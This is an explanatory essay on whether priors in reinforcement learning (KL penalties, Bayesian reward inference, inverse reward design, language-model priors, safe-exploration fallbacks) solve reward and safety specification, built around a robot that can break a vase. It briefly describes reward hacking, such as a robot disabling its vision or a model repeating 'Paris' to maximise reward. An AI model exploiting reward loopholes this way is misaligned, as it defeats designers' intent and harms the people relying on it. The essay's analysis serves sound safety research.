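# Do priors solve reward and safety specification, or only move the problem into choosing the prior?

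## What a prior is in reinforcement learning, and what it is asked to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by trial and error. The designer supplies a function that turns what happens into a number, the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more probable. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. The formal aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues, 2020) defines the return as the sum of the rewards over a whole run, with later rewards counted for less.

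A prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses that a learner holds before it sees any data from the task. In reinforcement learning, the hypotheses are mostly policies or reward functions. A prior can also cover whole decision problems, including both rewards and dynamics. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) traces this idea to 1998. Researchers propose priors to help with writing the reward, exploring, and staying safe while exploring. Sceptics answer that somebody still has to choose the prior.

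### A robot, a box and a vase

Suppose a household robot has to carry a box across a living room with a vase in the direct path. The robot can take a careful route around the vase or a shortcut that knocks it over. The designer wrote a reward for quick delivery, with no term for vases. The careful route earns 2 and the shortcut earns 3, so a policy that maximises this reward always breaks the vase.

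The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot cleans an office. In a household version in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a reward for faster cleaning leads the robot to break valuable objects. Subtracting points for a broken vase is easy once someone has thought of the vase. But a room contains many things like it (Amodei and colleagues mention electrical sockets and walls), and a reward that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest. A mismatch between what a designer wrote and what the designer meant is called misspecification. In a worse form, reward hacking, the learner finds a loophole. For example, a robot that earns reward for an environment free of messes can disable its own vision.

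Even with a perfect reward, the learner still has to find the behaviour that earns it. If it has only two routes to choose from, a few tries are enough. But a language model that picks from 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about $10^{94}$ possible replies of twenty tokens, so trying them at random will essentially never produce a good one. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) call reinforcement learning on natural-language tasks completely infeasible unless the policy starts from an already trained model.

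Trying things out can also cause damage. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that should experiment with mopping strategies but might try putting a wet mop in a power socket. Low reward is tolerable during learning, but the safety requirement has to hold in every episode, including the earliest ones, when the learner knows least.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use a prior to address this last difficulty in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious, mediocre policy obtained from old data or a simulator. While the robot explores, SOOPER adds the cost incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the robot takes its next intended action and then follows the cautious policy. Once that sum reaches a fixed budget, the cautious policy takes control. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode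 stays within the budget. The theorem assumes that the cautious policy is safe under every model of the environment compatible with what the designer knew at the outset, so a designer with an unsafe prior gets no guarantee.

### Priors over policies and priors over rewards

SOOPER's cautious policy is a policy prior, which is a distribution over actions that a learner starts from, falls back on, or is penalized for leaving. Other names for it in the literature are base policy and reference policy. In the robot example, the policy prior gives the careful route a probability of 0.99 and the shortcut 0.01, as it might if the robot had first learned to imitate people, who usually walk around vases.

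A reward prior is a distribution over the reward functions that the designer might have meant. Amodei and colleagues proposed an early version: the robot would be uncertain about its reward function, with a prior under which random changes to the environment are more likely to be bad than good. Data then turn the prior into a posterior, the distribution that results from Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(D)}$$

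Here $R$ is a candidate reward function, $D$ is the data, $P(R)$ is the prior and $P(R \mid D)$ is the posterior. The likelihood, $P(D \mid R)$, is the probability of the data if $R$ were the true reward. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir applied the rule to an expert's actions to infer a distribution over the rewards the expert may be pursuing.

The likelihood needs a model of how people act, commonly Boltzmann rationality. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) writes this as $P(a \mid s, R) \propto e^{\alpha Q(s,a,R)}$. The probability that the expert picks action $a$ in situation $s$ grows exponentially with $Q$, the long-term reward that follows from the action, and $\alpha$ sets how reliably the expert picks the better action.

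Suppose the robot gives two hypotheses a probability of one half each. Under the first, only speed matters, so the route around the vase is worth 2 and the shortcut 3, as before. Under the second, a broken vase also subtracts 10 points, so the shortcut is worth −7. The robot now watches a person walk around the vase. With $\alpha = 1$, a person who cared only about speed would do this about 27% of the time, and a person who minded about the vase would do it almost always. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the second hypothesis rises from 50% to 79% after one such walk and to 98% after three. The robot can also act before it is certain. If it acts on the average of the two reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, it goes around the vase as soon as the second hypothesis has more than a 10% chance of being true. Ramachandran and Amir showed that acting on the posterior average minimises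 the expected loss from choosing a wrong policy.

The example also shows two limits of updating a prior from observations. The support of a prior is the set of hypotheses to which it gives non-zero probability, and observations cannot add to it. If the designer never listed a reward function that penalises broken vases, its prior probability is zero, and it stays zero however many careful walkers are observed, because zero times any likelihood is zero. If the designer listed two such functions, one with a penalty of 10 and one with a penalty of 20, both predict the careful route almost every time, so observing this choice hardly changes their relative probabilities.

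The designer sets how far the data can move the prior. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) places a Gaussian prior on the reward parameters, with a variance that the designer tunes. As the variance shrinks towards zero, the procedure ignores the expert and returns the designer's first guess. The designer also picks a model of how people choose. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the framework accepts many expert models, each of which gives a different likelihood. The posterior can be computed exactly only in a few special cases, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so working systems approximate it.

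### The penalty for leaving a policy prior

With policy priors, designers more often use a penalty than an explicit application of Bayes' rule. The penalty needs a measure of how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from its prior $\pi_0$, and the standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The unit is the nat for a natural logarithm and the bit for a base-2 logarithm. In the vase case, a policy that always takes the careful route is 0.01 nats from the prior, and one that always takes the shortcut is 4.6 nats away.

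The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If they are swapped, the divergence between the prior and the always-careful policy becomes infinite, because the prior gives 1% probability to a route that the policy never takes. In the order that training uses, the divergence becomes infinite whenever the policy does something to which the prior gives zero probability. No finite reward can then make up for leaving the prior's support. Work on language models often assumes that this doesn't happen. For example, *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) assumes a reference policy with full support, meaning that every possible response has nonzero probability.

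KL-regularised reinforcement learning maximises expected reward minus the divergence, with a coefficient $\beta > 0$ as the exchange rate between them:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The best policy has a closed form, and the derivation is short. Put both terms under one sum:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}$$

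The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it need not sum to one. Let $Z = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$ be its sum, and define $\pi^*(a) = \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta} / Z$. Then

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z$$

The last term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the unique maximizer. The optimal policy is the prior reweighted by the exponential of reward over $\beta$. For multi-step tasks, Tirumala et al. and Brown et al. give the same form for each step, with the long-run value of an action in place of its immediate reward.

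For the robot, the odds of the shortcut against the careful route are

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99} \times e^{(3-2)/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$ the exponential is about 2.7, and the robot takes the shortcut about 2.7% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ the exponential is about 22,000, and the robot takes the shortcut about 99.6% of the time. The two routes are equally likely near $\beta = 0.22$. The prior and reward are the same in all these cases; only $\beta$ differs. Dividing $\beta$ by ten has the same effect as multiplying every reward by ten, so a designer can undo the prior's protection just by rescaling the reward.

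Even if a stricter prior cuts the prior probability of the shortcut a hundredfold, to one in ten thousand, the robot at $\beta = 0.1$ still takes it about 69% of the time. Only a prior probability of exactly zero rules out the shortcut at every $\beta$.

### Starting point, standing penalty, distribution to be updated

People say "prior" for three different arrangements, and the arrangements give different protection.

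A prior may serve only as a starting point. The designer copies the policy prior into the learner and then trains on reward alone, which amounts to setting $\beta = 0$. The robot's optimal policy is then to take the shortcut, whatever the starting probabilities were. The prior still affects how soon training discovers the shortcut, which the robot tries about one time in a hundred at first, and therefore what the policy looks like if training stops early. This arrangement is common in current language-model training. *DAPO* (2025) removes the KL penalty when training models to produce long chains of reasoning, on the grounds that such a model may move far from its initial distribution anyway. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) states the standard objective with its penalty and then sets $\beta$ to zero, citing recent practice. Tirumala and colleagues describe a related family of algorithms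 that update the reference policy during training, so the penalty limits the size of each step but does not necessarily constrain the final policy.

Under a standing penalty, the prior stays fixed and $\beta$ stays above zero, so the prior still influences the final policy however long training lasts. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, from October 2026, still uses this form. If the prior is uniform over actions, the penalty becomes a bonus for randomness, which is commonly used to maintain exploration. If the prior carries real knowledge, Tirumala and colleagues describe it as a constraint, a regulariser or a shaping reward, which is close to the objection that a prior is a reward term under another name. SOOPER's fallback prior also stays in force throughout training, but it acts through a switch at a threshold, whereas a penalty acts continuously.

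In the reward example, the prior is a distribution to be updated, and it is supposed to give way to evidence about which hypothesis is true. The difference between this kind of prior and one used as a starting point matters when the reward is badly written. More optimisation against the vase-blind reward of 2 and 3 moves a starting-point prior towards the shortcut, whereas more observations of careful people move a prior over rewards away from it, provided that the right reward function was in the prior's support.

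One model often fills two of these roles. Brown and colleagues describe how, in language-model training, the policy starts as a copy of a fine-tuned model, and the penalty then measures the policy's distance from that same model.

### In what sense a pretrained language model is a prior

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text. This gives a probability distribution over texts before anyone chooses a task, so it is natural to call it a "prior". Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that it is a prior in the Bayesian sense.

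Korbak and colleagues first considered training without a penalty. Plain reward maximisation puts all probability on the highest-scoring text, or shares it among texts that tie. Korbak's forum post on the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, describes a model that earned a reward of 1 whenever its text contained the word "Paris". One mention was enough, and infinitely many sentences would have qualified, but training converged on text that repeated the word as often as possible. Korbak and colleagues argued that a better reward does not remove the problem, because even a perfect reward has a maximum, and the policy collapses onto the text that achieves it.

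With the penalty, the optimal policy is $\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}/Z$, which has the form of Bayes' rule, with a prior multiplied by a factor for the evidence and divided by a normalising constant. To make the match exact, Korbak and colleagues introduced a yes-or-no variable for "this is optimal" and set the probability of "yes", given a text $x$, to $e^{r(x)}$, where rewards are never positive. Conditioning on "yes" then gives the optimal policy for $\beta = 1$, and rescaling the reward covers other values of $\beta$. Training with the penalty becomes variational inference, a standard technique that searches a family of distributions for the one closest to a posterior that nobody can compute directly.

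The reading is literal when $r(x)$ is the logarithm of the probability that text $x$ is inoffensive. The optimal policy is then the pretrained model's distribution over texts, conditional on inoffensiveness. Sampling from the pretrained model and discarding each draft with the probability that it is offensive would give the same distribution without further training. Korbak and colleagues concluded from this that defining the target distribution and approximating it are separate tasks, and that either can fail on its own.

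The analogy is weaker in other cases. The reward is typically a score from a reward model, a network that developers train on human preference data. The exponential of this score is not the probability of anything observed, but the designer chooses to treat it as evidence and sets its weight with $\beta$. The prior also differs from the reward prior in the vase example, which expressed a belief about what the designer wanted. A language model's probability for a text reflects how often such texts occur in its training data, and common texts are not always good. The reference policy is also usually not the raw pretrained model. Brown and colleagues used models that had already been fine-tuned with supervised learning on the dataset in question, so the "prior" included part of the task's own data before reinforcement learning began.

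The code also differs from the objective on paper. Programs cannot sum the KL divergence over all possible texts, so they estimate it from samples. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that several common ways of doing this push the policy in a direction that does not match the stated penalty. In one of them, the penalty's expected effect on the policy is zero. A version that the popular GRPO algorithm uses is also biased. When Shah and colleagues fine-tuned two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, the unbiased configuration gave better results, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training set. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the formal result probably does not cover training that merely stops early, before the policy has drifted far, and treats the theorem as suggestive of what happens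 in practice. Korbak and colleagues conceded that the Bayesian view did not yet explain some regularities of real training runs and gave little help in choosing settings.

Commenters under Korbak's post disagreed about a separate question, whether closeness to the pretrained model is desirable at all. One called it "more of a hack" and said that designers who want diverse or sensible output should put that into the reward and optimise it. This advice assumes that designers can write down the missing terms, which the vase example puts in doubt. Another commenter doubted that human feedback on hard tasks would ever be good enough to optimise without restraint, and so regarded closeness to existing data as an important protection. Korbak thought the difference was mostly philosophical and traced it to whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts.

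Some authors use the word even more broadly. *LMPriors* (2022) counts any bias that a language model adds to a learning procedure as a prior. In one experiment, a language model evaluated the moves of a robot described as not waterproof, and its evaluations of squares near water became part of the robot's reward. A pretrained model can thus supply a prior over actions or over rewards.

In every version the number 0.99 had to come from somewhere, so the question is whether priors solve the problem of specifying reward and safety or only move it into the choice of prior. One answer is that they solve a good part of it, because people's behaviour and writing already contain the knowledge about vases that the designer left out of the reward. The relocation objection is that they don't, because whoever sets the 0.99 is specifying what the robot should do, as whoever set the 3 was, and can get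 it wrong in the same ways. Some defenders of priors agree that the problem has moved but think this is an improvement, because a designer can inspect or run a prior before any optimisation begins. Others reply that nobody needs to set the number by hand, because a model can learn it from data at scale, though the model also learns whatever else the data contain.

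## The case that a prior supplies what the reward leaves out

A designer usually knows much more about a task than the reward function contains. Someone training a robot, for example, knows where it was tested, has often trained it on other tasks, and may already have a simulator or a slow but careful controller. A reward function that assigns 2 to one route and 3 to another includes none of this knowledge. Defenders of priors argue that a prior can bring it into training without anyone writing it out as reward terms. They consider this real specification, because the robot gets things right that its designer forgot to mention.

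### The written reward as evidence about the intended one

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward its designer wrote as an observation about what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to drive to a target across dirt and grass. She rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass, but never thinks of lava because her test environment has none. A robot that maximises her reward as written may drive through lava when it meets some. But if the robot is told that Alice tested it without lava, it can infer that a reward with a lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so the missing penalty is no evidence that she thinks lava is fine.

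To apply Bayes' rule here, the robot needs a model of how designers write rewards. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that Alice wrote down, $w$ a candidate for the weights she meant, and $\tilde M$ the environment she had in mind. A path's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of steps on grass. The likelihood is

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\right)$$

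where $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature count of the paths that the robot would take in $\tilde M$ if it optimised $\tilde w$. Alice is more likely to write a given reward if the behaviour it produces in her test environment is good by the standard she really has in mind. The constant $\beta$ sets how competent a reward designer the model takes her to be, and has nothing to do with the coefficient of a KL penalty. The posterior is then

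$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

The normaliser $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every reward that Alice could have written. Each term requires solving a planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated the sum in two ways. One samples a limited number of alternative rewards. The other sums over paths instead of rewards, which amounts to pretending that Alice gave $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour her reward produces in the test environment and running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

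Suppose the designer of the delivery robot tested it in a room without a vase. No path in that room breaks a vase, so the speed-only reward and the reward with a 10-point penalty explain what the designer wrote equally well. Applying Bayes' rule therefore doesn't change their prior probabilities. The robot learns nothing about vases from the written reward, so any caution it shows must come from the prior and from how it plans.

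Planning for the average reward would waste the uncertainty, since it is the same as planning with the mean of the distribution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sampled a set of reward functions from the posterior and chose the path with the best worst case:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

For the delivery robot, the worst case is 2 on the careful route and −7 on the shortcut, so a worst-case planner takes the careful route around the vase. A robot that acts on the average reward does the same only if it gives the vase penalty a probability above 10%. The worst-case planner can avoid the shortcut even if that probability is 1%, as long as the penalty hypothesis is in its sample, which happens about 63% of the time with 100 draws.

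The worst case also depends on where zero reward is set, because adding a constant to a feature can change which path looks worst. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results by scoring paths relative to typical behaviour in the training environment. They also found that taking the worst case separately at each step was more robust than taking it over a whole path. A single sampled reward function then only has to assign a low reward to one kind of terrain.

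"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. In one of the easier conditions, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. In the other, it had two sensors that agreed on everything in training but disagreed about lava, which one of them registered as the target, to imitate reward hacking. The harder conditions had no lava feature. Each cell gave the robot 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the designer's reward came either from a regression on 1,000 examples of familiar terrain or from a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and target.

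A robot using Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' method entered lava in a smaller share of runs than one that took the written reward literally. This was true both when lava had its own feature and when the robot had to detect it from the raw numbers. All methods did much worse with the classifier, which had to give every lava cell a label and sometimes labeled lava as the target.

Alice did not have to think of lava, but somebody had to give the robot features in which lava looks different from dirt, a family of linear reward functions, a prior over that family, a description of the test environment, a value for $\beta$, and the decision to plan for the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the method cannot work well unless the prior gives weight to something close to the true reward. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, for example, probably no linear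 function of those values would represent what Alice wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used simulated designers in their experiments and left studies with people to future work. Real designers may make systematic mistakes that the likelihood does not allow for.

The worst-case planner also has a drawback, because it avoids anything unfamiliar, including a giant pot of gold. It avoids lava because it cannot rule out that lava is bad, but it never learns that lava is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would have to ask their designers follow-up questions. Liampas (2023) built a version that does this in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*. The robot collects the environments it meets into batches and presents a few candidate reward functions. For each environment, a person picks the candidate that produces the best behaviour, and the posterior from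 one batch becomes the prior for the next. The robot can then learn how to treat features that nobody had foreseen, but every batch requires more human answers.

### Behaviour priors from related tasks

For exploration, the argument for priors is mostly about search. A robot that already knows how to walk can spend its trials on where to go. Tirumala and colleagues obtained such knowledge by training on a family of related tasks. Each task has its own policy, which earns the task's reward minus a KL penalty for departing from a prior that all the tasks share. The shared prior, in turn, learns to imitate the task policies without knowing which task is in force. For given task policies $\pi_k$, the best shared prior is

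$$\pi_0^*(a \mid x) = \sum_k p(k \mid x)\, \pi_k(a \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is everything so far in the run, and $p(k \mid x)$ is the probability that the robot is doing task $k$, given $x$. The prior behaves as if someone had picked a task at random and run that task's expert.

This is one way the number 0.99 might arise. If the household robot has learned to fetch cups, carry laundry and vacuum, and all three policies go around vases, then their mixture does too, and nobody has to choose the probability by hand. But this works only if the rewards for those tasks made the policies careful, because the mixture contains only what the task policies do.

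The prior is useful only if it receives less information than the policies do. With the same information it would copy them, and the penalty would have no effect. Tirumala and colleagues varied the prior's information in a task that required a simulated four-legged robot to push a box to one target and then walk to another. The robot earned 10 points for each part and a bonus of 50 for both. Policies easily got stuck walking to the target and never discovered that moving the box also earned points. A prior that received information only about the robot's own joints learned a general wandering gait, which helped. One that also received information about the box learned to push it around, and policies trained with this prior learned fastest. In three further tasks, training with a prior always beat training without one, and priors with partial information did better than priors with full information.

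They also tested whether a prior carries over to a harder problem. In the first stage, a simulated robot visited targets in random sequences, some of which were more common than others, and was always told which target came next. In the second, it had to visit four targets in a fixed order without being told the order. Priors from the first stage made learning considerably faster. The best prior had a memory and had learned which targets tended to follow which.

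The test was favourable because the order in the second stage was likely under the first stage's statistics. Tirumala and colleagues warn that narrowing the search helps only if the narrower space still contains the solution. They note that in the box task, a prior that favours pushing the box would probably be the wrong choice if the agent lost points for touching it.

The method replaces hand-written hints about movement with a set of training tasks, each with its own reward, and a choice of which observations to hide from the prior. Even the mathematical form of the prior matters. Suppose a robot should go left (−1) or right (+1) depending on a light that is hidden from the prior. A prior shaped like a single bell curve will peak near 0, which is never the right action.

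### Language models as action priors

A pretrained language model could make the family of training tasks unnecessary, because text already describes how people do many things. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2024) used a fixed language model to propose actions and reinforcement learning to choose among them. The language model takes a description of the situation and generates a free-form suggestion, which a simple rule converts into an available action. Repeating this $k$ times gives a list of candidates. A second, smaller network estimates the long-run reward of each candidate, and the robot picks one at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the estimates.

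As $k$ grows, this procedure approaches the KL-regularised optimum, with the language model as the prior. It also resembles a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a prior's actions. Training changes only the value estimates, so the language model needs no fine-tuning. With a small $k$, however, the prior restricts the robot more than the formula suggests, because the robot can only take actions on the list of candidates. An action with a probability of 1% under the language model appears among five candidates only about 5% of the time.

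Yan and colleagues tested the idea on text versions of household chores (ALFWorld) and cooking (Overcooked), and on a small grid game. ALFWorld is hard to explore from scratch because it offers up to 50 actions at a time, most of them plainly irrelevant to the chore. Yan and colleagues also used the candidate lists when learning from a fixed set of recorded experience, where they report that the language-model prior cut the number of samples needed by over 90%. Common sense helps a lot in these tasks. The environments also supplied the reward for success, and the researchers supplied the text descriptions and the rule that turned suggestions into actions.

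Physical control is harder because a robot's joints don't come with text descriptions. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Cache-Efficient Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with LLM-Derived Priors*, had people describe 200 to 300 states in words and trained a model to extend the descriptions to other states. They also stored the language model's suggestions and reused them in similar situations, cutting the number of queries by a factor of 3.8 to 4.7. On four text tasks, the method succeeded 90% to 96% of the time. On four simulated robot tasks, its final scores were 1% to 2% below those of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that uses no language model, but the differences were within the margins of error. Shihab and colleagues report 25% better sample efficiency overall, so the argument for using the language model on these robot tasks depends on faster learning.

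In *LaGO*, Liu, Huang and Wu (2026) avoided the need for words by feeding numerical states directly into Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, through small trained adapters. They fitted the adapters and a new output layer to expert demonstrations and froze the result. They then trained a separate, much smaller policy by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the frozen prior. Compared with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, without a prior, average success rose from 15.1% to 27.2% on a task of arranging balls and from 2.7% to 15.2% on a set of robot-arm tasks. On the hardest tasks, which the demonstrations did not cover, it rose from 0.7% to 14.0% with the balls and from 0.5% to 5.8% with the arm.

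These are large relative gains from a low base, but the baseline had no access to the demonstrations, so the comparison does not isolate the language model's contribution. A better clue comes from Liu and colleagues' repeat of the robot-arm experiment with TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. The results were clearly worse, and sometimes worse than with no prior. Both versions used the same kind of demonstrations, so the pretrained model does seem to matter, and a poor one can hurt performance.

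On the robot-arm tasks, however, the frozen prior alone outperformed the policy it was guiding. Liu and colleagues point out that the policy had only about 57,000 parameters, so the experiment could be read as compressing a large model's skill into a tiny one. Still, the prior contained more of the solution here than reinforcement learning extracted.

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, drew a much broader conclusion in his 2025 essay *The Second Half*. He divided reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the priors. For decades, he wrote, researchers had focused mainly on algorithms, less on environments, and hardly at all on priors, so nearly every experiment started from scratch. He thought they should have prioritized the three in the reverse order. By his account, OpenAI's early attempts to train general computer-using agents with reinforcement learning did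 not get far until language pretraining supplied the missing knowledge. He argued that once an agent had such a prior and could reason in language as one of its actions, the choice of algorithm became almost trivial.

Yao's evidence is the history of the field, which he watched from inside, and not a controlled comparison. The success of reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning on top of pretraining fits his account well. But his claim is about capability. He argued that a good prior lets a system learn a very wide range of tasks, not that it settles which tasks the system should do or what counts as doing them well. A reader can therefore accept Yao's ranking in full and still think that someone has to write the reward. Yao predicts that the field will turn to this problem next. His essay's title refers to a coming period in which defining problems and evaluating systems matter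 more than inventing training methods.

### Exploring without causing damage

A household robot learning a new route should not have to learn again to avoid walls. In *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019) extracted this kind of knowledge from tasks the robot had already solved. For every solved task, they calculated how much worse each action was than the best one available in the same situation. They then combined how bad an action was on average with how consistent that was across tasks, and a new reward function penalized the action if the combined score passed a threshold. They trained a prior on this reward and used it to screen the robot's exploratory moves. If a proposed move scored below average under the prior, the program rejected it 95% of the time and drew another.

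They also worked out how much protection an imperfect prior gives. Suppose that $U$ of the $|A|$ actions in a situation are unsafe, that the prior catches an unsafe action with probability $C$, and that the program consults the prior with probability $\rho$. Compared with exploring at random, the robot's chance of an unsafe exploratory action is multiplied by

$$1 - \frac{\rho\,(|A|\,C - U)}{|A| - U}$$

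With four actions, one of them unsafe, and $\rho = 0.95$, a perfect prior reduces unsafe exploration to 5% of its former level. A prior that identifies 90% of unsafe actions reduces it to about 18%, and one that identifies only a quarter gives no protection. However, Karimpanal and colleagues define an unsafe action as one that an ideally trained version of the prior would rate below average. The formula therefore measures how well the robot avoids what the earlier tasks penalised, which may not include everything that people would call dangerous.

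The robot learned to reach four destinations in a maze, then used the resulting prior while learning to reach a fifth. With the prior, it hit fewer obstacles and learned faster. Karimpanal and colleagues present it as an advantage that nobody had to write a safety constraint. Nobody wrote one for the fifth task, but the rewards for the first four already subtracted a point for every collision. In a harder simulation with twelve hazards, the prior again made exploration safer, but an algorithm that received a signal for constraint violations directly was much safer. The researchers also used the maze prior as a starting point for learning new priors in four altered mazes. It gave learning a head start in three, but was slightly worse than starting from nothing in the fourth, where most obstacles had moved two squares up and two to the right.

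Karimpanal and colleagues reduced the chance of unsafe actions but did not set a limit on harm. SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, does have such a limit. In SOOPER, a cautious policy takes over when predicted cost reaches a budget. The cautious policy also guides learning. SOOPER trains a new policy in a learned simulation and ends each run when the cautious policy would have taken over. The new policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned from that point on, so it does best by avoiding the takeover wherever it can safely earn more than the cautious policy. SOOPER also gives a bonus for visiting situations where the simulation is uncertain, which leads the robot to gather the data it needs to improve.

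With this design Wendl and colleagues could prove a result about performance as well as safety. Regret is the total reward lost, over all $N$ episodes, compared with the best policy that respects the budget. They show that with high probability it grows no faster than

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$$

up to a constant, where $\Gamma$ measures how much the robot can still learn about its environment from data. If $\Gamma$ grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The reason is that better knowledge of the environment makes the cost estimates less pessimistic, so the cautious policy takes over less and less often. A fixed KL penalty does not fade in this way.

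The proof needs strong assumptions besides a safe cautious policy. Random disturbances must follow a bell curve, and the environment, reward and cost must all change smoothly, at rates the designer can bound in advance. The robot's estimate of its own uncertainty must also be reliable. In practice, Wendl and colleagues measured uncertainty by the disagreement among a group of neural networks. They found this measure reliable, but the theorem does not cover it. The budget applies to the expected cost of an episode, so an unlucky run can exceed it. They leave stricter limits, on particular dangerous states, to future work.

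The experiments partly make up for the gap between the theorem and the code. Wendl and colleagues trained cautious policies in simulations with deliberately wrong physics, then let SOOPER learn under the correct physics. It stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks, and matched or beat every competing method that also stayed within it. All the methods began with the same cautious policy, and two used it only as a starting point, so the comparison helps show how best to use a safe prior once one has it. SOOPER also stayed within the limit when the cautious policy was trained on 2 million recorded steps instead of in a simulator.

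The most convincing test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The cautious policy came from a physics simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled that policy's reward and stayed within the safety limit throughout learning.

For the race car, the designer no longer had to find a way around the tyres that was both safe and fast. This removes a substantial part of the work, since the hard part of safe exploration is learning about danger without running into it. The designer still had to provide an initial safe way around the tyres, along with the simulator, the budget and the cost function. Wendl and colleagues say that keeping cost separate from reward prevents a robot from earning reward through harmful behaviour, but this is true only of harms that the cost function counts. If the cost function has no term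 for vases, SOOPER can break one in every episode and the theorem will still hold.

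## The objection that the prior is itself a specification

SOOPER guards only against the harms its designer thought to list, and sceptics think that priors in general have the same weakness. In their view, choosing a prior is just writing a specification in a different notation. A short proof shows that this is literally true for a policy prior with a standing KL penalty.

### A policy prior rewritten as a reward

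Splitting the logarithm in the KL-regularised objective separates the prior $\pi_0$ from the policy $\pi$:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\big[\,r(a) + \beta \log \pi_0(a)\,\big] - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a)$$

The second term is a bonus for acting at random and does not depend on the prior. A learner with a uniform prior over $n$ actions and the reward $r + \beta \log \pi_0$ has the same objective minus the constant $\beta \log n$, so it has the same best policy. The policy prior therefore has the same effect as adding $\beta \log \pi_0$ to the reward.

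For the delivery robot with $\beta = 1$, the prior of 0.99 and 0.01 adds −0.01 to the careful route's reward and −4.6 to the shortcut's, so the rewards change from 2 and 3 to 1.99 and −1.6. A robot with these new rewards and a uniform prior takes the shortcut 2.7% of the time, the same as the original robot with its prior. The original robot therefore behaves as if it had a vase penalty of about 4.6 points, though nobody wrote one down.

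The conversion also works in reverse. A designer who wants a penalty of 10 points can leave the reward alone and set the prior odds of the shortcut at 1 to 22,000. The penalty is proportional to $\beta$, which is why the prior protected the vase so poorly at $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty was then only 0.46 points, less than the one point the robot gains by taking the shortcut. To restore the 4.6-point penalty at that $\beta$, the designer would have to lower the shortcut's prior probability to about $10^{-20}$.

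So a designer can make the same mistakes in a prior as in a reward. A designer who forgets about vases and gives both routes equal prior probability adds the same constant to both rewards, so the prior does nothing to protect the vases.

But the identity concerns only the best policy. It doesn't imply that the two learners find that policy equally fast, or that the two specifications take equal work. For a language model, the extra reward is $\beta$ times the log-probability that the pretrained model gives to a text. Nobody could write that function by hand, yet developers get it from pretraining without thinking of each thing it discourages. The identity also doesn't cover a prior used only as a starting point, because $\beta$ is then zero and the extra term vanishes.

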